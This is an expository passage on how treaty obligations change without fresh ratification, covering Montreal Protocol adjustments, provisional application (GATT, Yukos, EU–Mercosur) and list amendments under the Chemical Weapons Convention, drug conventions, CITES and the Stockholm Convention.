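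This meant that Congress did not need to pass a new statute for the 2007 adjustment, the step that had delayed American ratification of the nuclear amendment for nearly seven years. EPA published its rule on 15 December 2009, and the rule took effect on 1 January 2010, the day the 75% cut began. The arrangement resembles British ambulatory reference, except that an agency writes a new regulation for each adjustment.

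Congress can also limit how far US rules follow adjustments to the protocol. In 1998 it told EPA not to end methyl bromide production before 2005, and to adopt a schedule that followed the protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998 but was no stricter. If the Parties had later brought the phaseout date forward again, this limit would have conflicted with the general preference for the stricter provision, and it is not clear which would have prevailed.

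### *NRDC v. EPA* and decisions made after ratification

The 2006 appeals court case was about another kind of decision by the Parties. The protocol banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the Parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also told governments to take available stocks into account and to minimize use.

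EPA authorized the full amounts, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. NRDC argued that EPA should have subtracted existing stocks from new production, reserved those stocks for critical users and considered whether a smaller amount would be enough. EPA replied that it had respected the agreed quantities and that the other conditions were only recommendations.

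The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on 29 August 2006. It held that the Parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", so a federal court could not enforce them even if EPA had departed from them. The protocol left the conditions for the exemption to later negotiation, and the court treated it as an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce. The Parties had also set the 2006 exemptions without starting non-compliance proceedings against the United States, which suggested to the court that they saw the decisions as political commitments.

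The court supported this reading with a constitutional argument. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fuel. If the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law.

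The court chose an interpretation that avoided the question of whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. A case note published by the American Society of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), classes the court's constitutional remarks as dicta, which later courts need not follow. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008) reports that the same court rejected another challenge to methyl bromide exemptions in January 2008.

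Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, argues that the ruling would cripple Congress's power to make treaties that adapt to change. He rejects the comparison with speed limits because the imaginary fuel treaty did not mention them, while the protocol banned methyl bromide and let the Parties decide on exceptions. This is a good point, because no American producer could have claimed a critical-use exemption without a decision by the Parties. Cotter also relies on Article 2(9)(d), which makes adjustments binding, but this is weaker support because NRDC and EPA had both told the court that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments.

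### How far the reasoning reaches adjustments

The holding does not cover adjustments. The court noted in two footnotes that Congress had included them in the act's definition of the protocol. It also limited its conclusion to side agreements reached "without congressional action", and Congress had acted on adjustments in 1990. The protocol states that adjustments are binding, but the court found no similar language for the conditions on critical uses.

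A court worried about the constitutional limits on delegation could also object if adjustments became enforceable federal law as soon as the Parties adopted them. Congress approved the definition before anyone had proposed the 1995, 1997 or 2007 adjustments, so the Parties would have changed American law without a new vote by the House or Senate. The statute would still give the government a much stronger defence than it had for the methyl bromide decisions.

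EPA's role makes such a ruling less likely. Companies must follow EPA's regulation, which the agency adopts under a statute and American courts can review. The Clean Air Act gives EPA two grounds for a faster phase-out besides an adjustment by the Parties: scientific evidence that one may be necessary, and substitutes that make one practicable. EPA needed only one ground in 2009 but relied on all three, so a court could have upheld the rule on domestic grounds without deciding whether the Parties had made American law. But if EPA opposed an adjustment and refused to act, a court might have to decide whether the Parties' decision alone could compel it to.

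## Applying a treaty before it is in force

A treaty applied provisionally still needs ratification, unlike an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but its obligations can start before then. A government can sign a treaty, begin applying it the same day and then spend years seeking its parliament's approval.

The latest major example is a trade agreement between the European Union and the Mercosur countries of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. EU governments authorized its provisional application on 9 January 2026. Provisional application began less than four months later, on 1 May, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland v Council* (2026).

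Provisional application is common, especially in treaties between two parties. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) cites a collection of 59 West African treaties, 48 of which provided for it.

### What Article 25 says and what it leaves open

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty or part of a treaty applies provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the other states that it does not intend to become a Party.

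The article does not cover how states can reach such an agreement or what legal effect it has. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed both in its 12 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission considers most of them to describe existing law. The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of them on 9 December 2021 and encouraged their wide circulation.

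If a treaty does not provide for early application, states can agree to it in a separate treaty or through a decision of an international organization or conference. A single state can also declare that it will apply the treaty early, but the other states must expressly accept the declaration. Early application can begin at signature, on a fixed date, when a state gives notice or when an organization decides.

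Provisional application normally creates binding duties. A state that breaks them is responsible under international law, as it would be if the treaty were in force, unless the states have agreed on a different effect.

Provisional application is still not identical to entry into force. Early drafts of Article 25 used the term "provisional entry into force", and the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention changed this to "application", according to the UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013). The main practical difference is that leaving is easier. The International Law Commission chose not to set a general notice period, so a state's exit can take effect as soon as the others receive its notice. A state can also end provisional application while still planning to ratify the treaty. Ending it does not normally cancel rights that arose while it lasted.

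Domestic law limits provisional application mainly before a government agrees to it, and some constitutions do not allow it at all. Once a government has agreed, it cannot use its own law to justify breaking the treaty. It can argue that its consent was invalid only if giving that consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may consent.

States that want more protection have to write it into the agreement. Many trade agreements of the European Free Trade Association, for example, allow early application only if a state's "constitutional requirements permit". The wording of such a clause can matter a great deal, as it did for Russia in the Yukos case.

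### Forty-seven years of provisional trade rules

In October 1947, 23 governments finished negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs and set common rules for trade in goods. They expected a new International Trade Organization to administer it. To avoid waiting, eight of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application and began applying the agreement on 1 January 1948.

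The organization was never created, largely because the US Congress did not approve its charter. The GATT itself never formally entered into force, because that required formal acceptance by governments accounting for 85% of its members' trade. It nevertheless had 128 members by the end of 1994, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it the following year. A member could leave the provisional arrangement on 60 days' notice, but very few did, so an agreement can be stable even when members can leave easily.

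An exception for existing laws made it easier to start applying the GATT quickly. Governments had to fully apply the tariff cuts and the rule of equal treatment among members. They had to apply Part II, which contained most of the other trade rules, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". A government could therefore join without first asking its legislature to repeal any laws. The United States, for instance, could keep charging extra duties on subsidized imports without showing that the imports had harmed American producers, although the GATT otherwise required this.

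The exception had no end date, so it gave governments a reason to keep old laws. It also led to disputes over what counted as an existing law. For example, US copyright law restricted imports of certain books printed abroad, and Congress extended the restriction in 1982 when it was due to expire. A GATT panel found in 1984 that the exception did not cover the extension. The WTO agreements ended the general exception in 1995 but kept a narrow one for laws such as the US requirement to use domestically built ships between US ports.

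### Syria's declaration and other early steps in arms control

After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure to give up its chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The convention enters into force for a new Party 30 days after it joins, which for Syria was 14 October, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention immediately.

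The convention does not provide for early application, and its negotiators had not discussed the possibility. According to the International Law Commission, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, replied that he would forward Syria's "request" to the Parties through the depositary. None of the Parties objected.

The Commission uses Syria as an example of a declaration by a single state, but the example fits poorly with its rule that the other states must expressly accept such a declaration. Decisions made two weeks after Syria's declaration may have provided that acceptance. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set a timetable for destroying the weapons, and the UN Security Council passed a resolution that noted Syria's early application of the convention and required Syria to follow the timetable. Inspectors arrived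 in Damascus on 1 October, 13 days before the convention entered into force for Syria.

The declaration therefore covered only a fixed waiting period of 30 days. Syria had already given its final consent, so no later vote in parliament could undo it. The declaration's own effect is also hard to determine, because the Security Council's decision bound Syria anyway. The declaration did not guarantee compliance either, as OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

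The United States and Russia took a more limited approach in New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They signed it on 8 April 2010, and its protocol listed provisions that would apply from that day. The limits on weapons and the right to inspect each other's bases did not apply until the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011. The earlier START treaty had expired in December 2009, so there were no on-site inspections under either treaty for 14 months.

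Early application could have closed part of that gap, but the two governments chose not to use it for inspections, which would have given each side access to sensitive military sites before the US Senate and the Russian parliament had voted. Governments are often least willing to start the most intrusive duties in an arms agreement early, even though a short interruption in inspections can damage trust.

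### How the Energy Charter Treaty bound Russia

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investment in energy. Russia signed it in December 1994. The government sent it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in August 1996, but the Duma never approved it, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020). In August 2009 Russia announced that it did not intend to become a Party.

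Article 45 of the treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally, as far as this was "not inconsistent with" their constitutions, laws or regulations. A government could opt out by declaring at signature that it could not accept provisional application, but Russia did not.

The dispute concerned Yukos, a large Russian oil company. The High Court of England and Wales' *Hulley v Russia* (2026) sets out its history. Between 2003 and 2006, Russia sent Yukos tax demands of more than $24 billion, which it could not pay. Its main production business was sold at auction in December 2004 for $9.37 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired it. Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006. Three companies that had owned about 61% of its shares brought claims under Article 26 of the treaty, which lets foreign investors take a government to international arbitration.

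The arbitrators accepted jurisdiction on 30 November 2009. On 18 July 2014 they found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the investment and awarded the shareholders just over $50 billion, plus interest and costs. They had reduced the damages by 25% because Yukos had committed some tax fraud.

Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, since the arbitration had taken place in The Hague. It argued that it had never agreed to arbitrate. The outcome depended on how to read the limit in Article 45, and there were three main interpretations:

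- The arbitrators asked whether Russian law allowed provisional application of treaties in general. They concluded that it did, so the whole treaty applied.
- Russia compared each article of the treaty with its own law. It argued that Article 26 did not apply because Russian law did not itself provide for arbitration of such disputes. The District Court of The Hague agreed in 2016 and set the awards aside.
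- The Hague Court of Appeal asked whether Russian law excluded certain kinds of treaty provision from provisional application. It found no rule that excluded arbitration, and it restored the awards in 2020.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2021) rejected Russia's interpretation on 5 November 2021. It held that "not inconsistent with" requires only that the treaty and national law not conflict; national law need not already contain a similar rule. Otherwise, an investor could rely on the treaty only where domestic law already gave the same protection, and provisional application would have no practical significance.

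The Supreme Court considered the appeal court's interpretation of the limit correct "for the time being" but not beyond doubt. It did not need to settle the question because Russia would have lost either way. The appeal court had also found that two Russian investment laws expressly allowed international arbitration, and the Supreme Court could not review that reading of Russian law.

Three sets of judges gave the same clause three different meanings, and 12 years passed between the first ruling on jurisdiction and the Supreme Court's judgment. Drafters would be much clearer if they listed the articles that apply early instead of referring generally to every signatory's laws.

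### Where the Yukos litigation stands

In 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court sent one issue back to a lower court: Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that claim in February 2024. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025 and called this "a definitive end" to the Dutch case, AP (2025) reported. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

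The shareholders are still trying to collect the money. They started a case in England in 2015, and on 2 March 2026 the High Court ruled that they were entitled to judgment for the full damages plus interest. It left open whether they could also recover their arbitration costs. Russia has appealed. Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to provide nearly £1 million in security, citing a "real risk" that it might not pay if it lost.

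A US federal court in Washington has considered pausing the shareholders' enforcement suit until an appeals court decides another case that raises the same issue, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*. Two of the companies are also asking Belgian courts to let them seize Russian assets held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (5 October 2026).

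Russia's 2009 notice did not help it with these claims, because they concerned events from when the treaty applied. A government can end provisional application quickly and still face claims long afterward, because the treaty protects investments made during provisional application for another 20 years, which for Russia means until 2029.

### Applying an amendment early

An amendment that needs ratification is usually a treaty in its own right, so states can apply it provisionally too. But the existing text still governs relations with any Party that does not apply the amendment early. Early application therefore works best if each Party can start without the others having to change anything.

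Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights met that condition. It amended the Convention to help the European Court of Human Rights deal with its backlog, partly by letting a single judge reject plainly inadmissible complaints. Every Party had to ratify it before it could enter into force, and for years Russia did not. In May 2009 the Parties agreed in Madrid that any state could accept certain parts of the protocol early by declaration. The International Law Commission lists ten that did so, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each complaint is against a particular state, so the court could use the new procedures for complaints against those ten and the old ones for the rest. Russia ratified in 2010, and the protocol entered into force for all Parties that June.

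The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, was a harder case. The protocol's first emissions targets for developed countries ended in December 2012. On 8 December, 24 days before the next period began, governments meeting in Doha adopted an amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the Parties, or 144 of 192. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

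Governments had foreseen a delay, though probably not one of eight years. At Doha, they recognized that Parties could apply the amendment provisionally and asked those that did so to notify the depositary. The others were to carry out their commitments from 1 January 2013 in a way consistent with their national laws. This let the reporting rules and the protocol's carbon market continue and gave willing governments a common basis for action. The European Union had promised a 20% cut in emissions from 1990 levels and could pursue it under laws it had passed in 2009, although it did not formally accept the amendment until December 2017.

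Early application could not add countries to the amendment. Japan, Russia and New Zealand had declined to take new targets, Canada had left the protocol, and the United States had never joined. It also could not make the targets fully binding on governments that chose to follow them only through domestic law. It may have slowed acceptance, since a government that was already meeting its target had little reason to seek parliamentary approval quickly.

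If an agreement is updated often, early application could put a new rule into effect among willing states within days of adoption. It would help little if the rule depended on a state that opposed it. Tacit acceptance covers more states, because it also includes those whose governments have done nothing.

### Binding a country before its parliament votes

Critics of provisional application object that it lets ministers or diplomats create legal duties before asking parliament. By the time parliament votes, companies may have invested and other countries may have changed their own rules, which makes it harder to reject the treaty. The US court ruling on methyl bromide raised a related worry about decisions made abroad after Congress had approved a treaty, but under provisional application the legislature may not have approved anything yet.

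The Yukos case is the strongest evidence for this objection. The Duma never approved the Energy Charter Treaty, yet Russia owes damages under it for measures it took nine years or more after signing. Russian law required the government to send such treaties to the Duma within six months. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's judgment, the Hague Court of Appeal held that missing this deadline did not affect Russia's duties under the treaty. Countries also applied the GATT provisionally for decades. For years, Congress included a sentence in American trade laws to make clear that it was neither approving nor disapproving the agreement.

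The EU–Mercosur agreement has revived the argument. Its negotiators put the trade rules in an interim agreement that can start without the national ratifications needed for a wider partnership agreement. In January 2026 the European Parliament narrowly voted to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the deal was lawful. The answer could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). If Parliament waits until then to vote on the agreement, the trade rules will already have applied for more than a year and a half.

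Poland sued on 10 May 2026 to annul the decision on early application. It argued that the EU institutions had put selected economic interests ahead of the EU's own treaties, and that if they succeeded, they would be encouraged to do it again. It also warned that EU farmers would earn less and that food grown with chemicals banned in the EU could harm people's health. On 29 September the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to suspend the decision while the case continues, because Poland had not shown that the decision was likely to cause serious and irreparable damage. The court has not yet decided whether the decision was lawful.

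The International Law Commission describes early application as voluntary and says that it is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". But a government that has agreed to it can rarely escape its duties by showing that it bypassed those procedures, so the safeguards that matter are the ones that drafters put into the treaty.

States can apply only certain articles of a treaty early, as they did with New START. If the Energy Charter Treaty had excluded Article 26 from early application, the shareholders could not have used it to bring Russia before arbitrators. But the treaty would also have been less useful to investors during those years, because they could not have enforced their rights that way. Governments would give up less by starting technical duties early, such as reporting or exchanging data, and parliaments would have less to object to.

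Time limits put pressure on governments to hold the vote. The EU and the United Kingdom applied their trade agreement from 1 January 2021 with an end date, which they extended once, to 30 April. The European Parliament approved it in the last week of April. A deadline can also end a state's participation. The United States was a provisional member of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, until November 1998, when its membership lapsed because the Senate had not approved the underlying treaty. A time limit would still have left Russia liable for anything it did before the deadline.

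The third safeguard is to have a treaty apply early only to states that declare they will apply it. The Arms Trade Treaty allows a state to make this declaration for two articles, which ban some weapons transfers and require governments to assess the risks of others. A state that makes no declaration has no early duties. The Energy Charter Treaty used the opposite default, and Russia became bound because its government did not opt out when it signed. Requiring a declaration gives a parliament more opportunity to intervene, but only if domestic law makes the government consult it first. However, as with explicit acceptance, a state is left out if its government is too busy to act.

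## Adding items to a controlled list: nerve agents, drugs, wildlife and pollutants

Early application binds only the states that agree to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria agreed in 2013 to apply early, also has a procedure that can bind every Party to a change without ratification, including Parties that opposed it. Governments use this procedure to update the convention's lists of toxic chemicals, called Schedules. Unlike an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, such a change can add new chemicals.

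Governments first changed the Schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The new listing became binding 27 months after the attack, and only six of those months were the fixed waiting period at the end.

### Two ways to change the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendments very difficult. One-third of the Parties must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all Parties must then vote for the amendment, with no votes against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The amendment binds all Parties 30 days after the last of these ratifications. The convention has 193 Parties, so at least 97 would have to vote in favour and ratify, and each additional vote in favour would require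 another ratification.

A simplified procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including all changes to the Schedules. It does not cover the rules for challenge inspections, which a Party can request when it suspects another of breaking the convention. The steps are as follows:

1. A Party sends a proposal to the head of the OPCW, the Director-General, who forwards it to all the other Parties.
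2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council, on which 41 Parties sit, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. All Parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any Party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every Party has a vote, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies the Parties of the decision. An approved change enters into force for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

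A single objection ends the silent procedure, whereas blocking a SOLAS amendment takes objections from more than a third of the Parties. But the objection only moves the decision to the Conference. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and a government that loses the vote cannot opt out.

### From Salisbury to a binding listing

The Salisbury attack on 4 March 2018 poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to the United Kingdom, and his daughter. The United Kingdom accused Russia, which denied any involvement. In April, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that the British had correctly identified the chemical, a Novichok that was not on the Schedules. In June, a Novichok in a discarded perfume bottle poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

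Governments started to discuss a listing almost at once. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recalls that Guatemala suggested it on 4 April and that Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change two weeks later. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the governments did not fully appreciate that a Party had to submit a formal proposal. On 16 October, more than seven months after the attack, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal covering two large families of Novichoks.

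Russia submitted a rival proposal on 29 November. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, describe its five parts. Two covered a small share of the chemicals in the joint proposal, and a third added one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth contained chemicals that some publications had identified as Novichoks.

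On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia disassociated itself from the decision, according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). In February the Council rejected the Russian package because members could not agree that its fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list.

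Russia objected to the first recommendation on 9 April, five days before the 90-day period ended, and Burundi objected to the second. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November. Russia offered to merge them, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) dates the Director-General's notice to 10 December and entry into force for all Parties to 7 June 2020.

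| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and diplomacy before a formal proposal | 4 March to 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Evaluation and Council recommendation | 16 October 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection period, until Russia objected | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Talks and the wait for the Conference | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Preparation of the notice | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 |
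| Fixed wait after the notice | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The objection period and the final wait together took 265 of the 826 days, or just under a third. Governments and OPCW officials spent most of the rest investigating, drafting and negotiating. Governments also spent some of the 232 days before the Conference waiting for its annual session, so an agreement in May would not have led to an earlier vote unless they had called a special session.

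If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have become binding around mid-October 2019, a year after it was submitted. The Russian objection therefore delayed it by about eight months, but led to the extra Novichok and the carbamates being added to the Schedules, and Russia supported the result.

The title page of the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, one of the sponsors. That is eight months after the OPCW's date for every Party. The convention does not let a Party choose a later date for itself, so Canada may have needed the extra time for steps in its domestic law.

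### What the listing changed

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal in 2018, because the convention defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The Schedules only identify the chemicals that need declarations and inspections. According to their introduction, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

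The listing brought Novichoks into that inspection system. A Party that makes them at a permitted facility must now declare the site, report planned work every year and accept inspections. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt.

Parties did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of a research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok programme began. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre, and it would not have to declare the site if it finished before June 2020. A long wait before entry into force can help a government that wants to avoid an inspection, as well as one that needs time to prepare.

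Western governments' reluctance to propose listing Novichoks, more than the procedure, kept them off the Schedules for so long. These governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. No government submitted a proposal until more than 20 years after the convention entered into force in 1997.

### Drug controls that start on receipt of a notice

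A new drug listing can bind governments on the day they receive notice of it. Under Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, decides on listings on the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Commission adopts them by simple majority, according to CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties continued* (2025), a record of its meetings.

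The UN Secretary-General then notifies governments, and the decision takes effect for each Party when it receives the notice. Parties cannot opt out, but they have 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision. The controls continue to apply during the review.

In March 2026 the Commission added two nitazenes, a group of powerful synthetic opioids. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General sent the notice on 29 May and that the controls applied from that day. At the same session the Commission listed a synthetic cannabinoid under a separate 1971 convention, which gives most Parties 180 days to prepare. That listing took effect on 25 November.

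The 1961 convention sets no waiting period, but the notice itself came 11 weeks after the session. A year earlier, the notice took more than 12 weeks. The Commission added four nitazenes at a session that ended on 14 March 2025, and the notice followed on 9 June, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025).

Gathering the evidence takes much longer. Countries first reported the two nitazenes in 2021 and 2023 and the cannabinoid in 2015, but WHO's experts recommended controlling them only after a meeting in October 2025. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can act sooner by requiring all Parties to control a substance provisionally while WHO assesses it.

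### Opting out of wildlife and pollutant listings

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lists species in appendices. Appendix I bans most commercial trade in the species it lists, and Appendix II requires export permits. Two-thirds of the Parties present and voting can change either list at one of their regular meetings. Under Article XV, the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, except for Parties that enter a reservation during that time.

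The latest meeting, in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, ended on 5 December 2025, so its changes took effect on 5 March 2026 unless the Parties had set a later date. The changes included moving whale sharks, manta rays and devil rays to Appendix I.

Other Parties treat a state with a reservation as a non-Party for trade in that species. This limits its market, but two states with the same reservation can keep trading with each other. Iceland and Norway have exported whale meat to Japan in this way.

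The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in animals and people. A new listing normally binds a Party one year after the depositary's notice unless the Party opts out. But a state can declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only once it ratifies them. Australia, India and China all made this declaration.

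By the early 2020s, the Parties had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11. China has since accepted several more, including short-chain chlorinated paraffins, industrial additives used in metalworking and plastics. That listing took effect for China in June 2023. The Parties agreed on further additions in 2023 and 2025, so a state that wants to catch up has to keep ratifying new additions.

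These figures do not show which chemicals are legal in each country. Australia, for example, banned three listed PFAS chemicals under its own law from July 2025, with some exceptions. But its trading partners cannot hold it to that ban under the treaty unless it accepts the listings.

| List | Who adopts a change | When it takes effect | Can a Party stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons Schedules | The Council if no Party objects, otherwise the Conference | 180 days after notice | No |
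| Drug schedules, 1961 convention | A majority of the Commission's members voting | On receipt of notice | No |
| CITES appendices | Two-thirds of Parties voting | 90 days after the meeting | Yes, by entering a reservation |
| Stockholm annexes | Three-quarters of Parties voting if consensus fails | One year after notice | Yes, by opting out; some Parties are bound only if they ratify |

### Why lists change faster than general duties

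Adding an item to a list extends duties that every Party has already accepted. Parliaments approved the duty to declare Schedule 1 chemicals when they approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, so in 2019 governments only had to decide whether certain chemicals belonged on the list. Changing the rules for challenge inspections would have required the ordinary amendment procedure, under which Russia could have blocked the change with one vote.

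The convention also contains criteria for listing chemicals, which gave governments a way to settle part of the dispute over Novichoks. The OPCW's officials concluded that the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Other governments could cite that finding when they rejected the fifth part, and Russia could drop that part without giving up the rest.

The cost of a listing probably matters as much as the procedure. The OPCW's scientific advisers found no commercial uses for the Novichok families they reviewed, so hardly any company had a reason to oppose the change. The three drugs the Commission listed in March 2026 also had no recognized medical use, according to WHO (2026). Fishing, timber and chemical companies can lose legal business from a CITES or Stockholm listing, and of the four treaties, only these two let governments opt out of a listing. Four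 treaties are too few to prove the connection, but governments would have had an obvious reason to ask for an opt-out where their industries were at risk.

### New variants and unlisted substances

A list covers only what governments have already identified. An official from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime told the Commission that the office had recorded 254 new psychoactive substances by 2013 and more than 1,400 by December 2025, according to a summary of the speech in CND Blog's *CND reconvened 68th session* (2025). The Commission had listed 89 of them. Many of the others may never have become common enough to need international control, so the low share does not by itself indicate failure.

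Nitazenes are a clearer example because chemists keep making new versions of the same type of drug. According to UNODC's *Nitazenes*, 35 have appeared since 2019. WHO's experts planned to review another, etomethazene, in October 2026, so the Commission could not vote on it until its next session. According to CND Blog, a lawyer at one of the Commission's meetings called the system "reactive rather than proactive".

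Manufacturers of industrial chemicals can also switch from a listed substance to a closely related one. The Stockholm Parties listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2017. Companies replaced some of them with medium-chain versions, which the Parties listed in 2025.

The consequences of leaving a substance off the list depend on whether the treaty also has a general rule. The 1961 convention does not require governments to ban or license a new opioid that it does not list, although they can do so under national law. An unlisted nerve agent is not subject to declarations and routine inspections, but the general-purpose criterion still makes it illegal as a weapon.

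The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024. The European Union considers epibatidine, a natural toxin, the "highly likely" cause and has imposed sanctions on Russian military officials and researchers, according to Politis' *EU Sanctions Six Russian Scientists Over Chemical Weapons Programme*. Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but not epibatidine. The convention's broader definition still applies, because it covers any toxic chemical used for assassination, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, points out (FDD, 2026). Governments can therefore treat such a poisoning as a violation afterwards, but the definition does not provide for inspections of the laboratory beforehand.

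### Listing one substance or a whole family

Governments can cover future variants by listing a family of substances instead of individual ones. The two Novichok proposals differed sharply on this point. Each Novichok in the joint proposal's families has a fixed core and four positions where chemists can attach different groups of atoms, including chains of up to ten carbon atoms at each position.

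Kelle shows that such a definition covers about 300 billion molecules, leaving out ring-shaped groups. There are 879 possible chains. Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options for each. The other two positions form a pair with 386,760 possible combinations, so the total is 880 × 880 × 386,760. The matching parts of Russia's proposal allowed only one or two carbon atoms in each chain and covered seven molecules.

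Critics of the joint proposal, including Russia, argued that such a broad definition might include chemicals that were not very toxic. They also pointed out that two families might still not cover every Novichok. Including less toxic chemicals matters little when nobody sells them, but it would matter much more for a family that included common medicines or plastics.

Events soon supported the second criticism. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that listing the extra Novichok from Russia's proposal as a single chemical would let others develop close variants that the Schedules did not cover. They recommended listing its whole family and another missing family. In August 2020, two months after the new Schedule took effect, someone poisoned Navalny with a nerve agent that was on none of the Schedules, although they covered billions of molecules. Its structure combined features of several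 of the newly listed chemicals.

Family listings are harder to justify under the 1961 drug convention, because WHO must find that a substance is liable to abuse and causes harm similar to that of drugs already listed. Experts cannot easily show this for a molecule that nobody has taken. Some governments control whole families under national law. One delegation told the Commission in March 2026 that its country had placed nitazenes under "generic control" to stay ahead of new variants, according to CND Blog's *Plenary Wednesday morning session* (2026).

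CITES lets governments list a species because it looks like a protected one. At the Samarkand meeting, the Parties rejected a proposal to add all freshwater eels to Appendix II on this basis. The European eel was already listed, but young eels of different species are hard to tell apart, so smugglers can sell protected eels as unprotected ones. The proposal would have extended permit requirements to large legal fisheries.

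The Stockholm Parties have also defined a family of chemicals by what its members break down into. In 2019 they listed PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick and stain-resistant products, together with substances that break down into it. This definition can cover a chemical that no company has made yet. But manufacturers and regulators need to know how a substance breaks down to apply the definition, and customs officers cannot learn that from its name.

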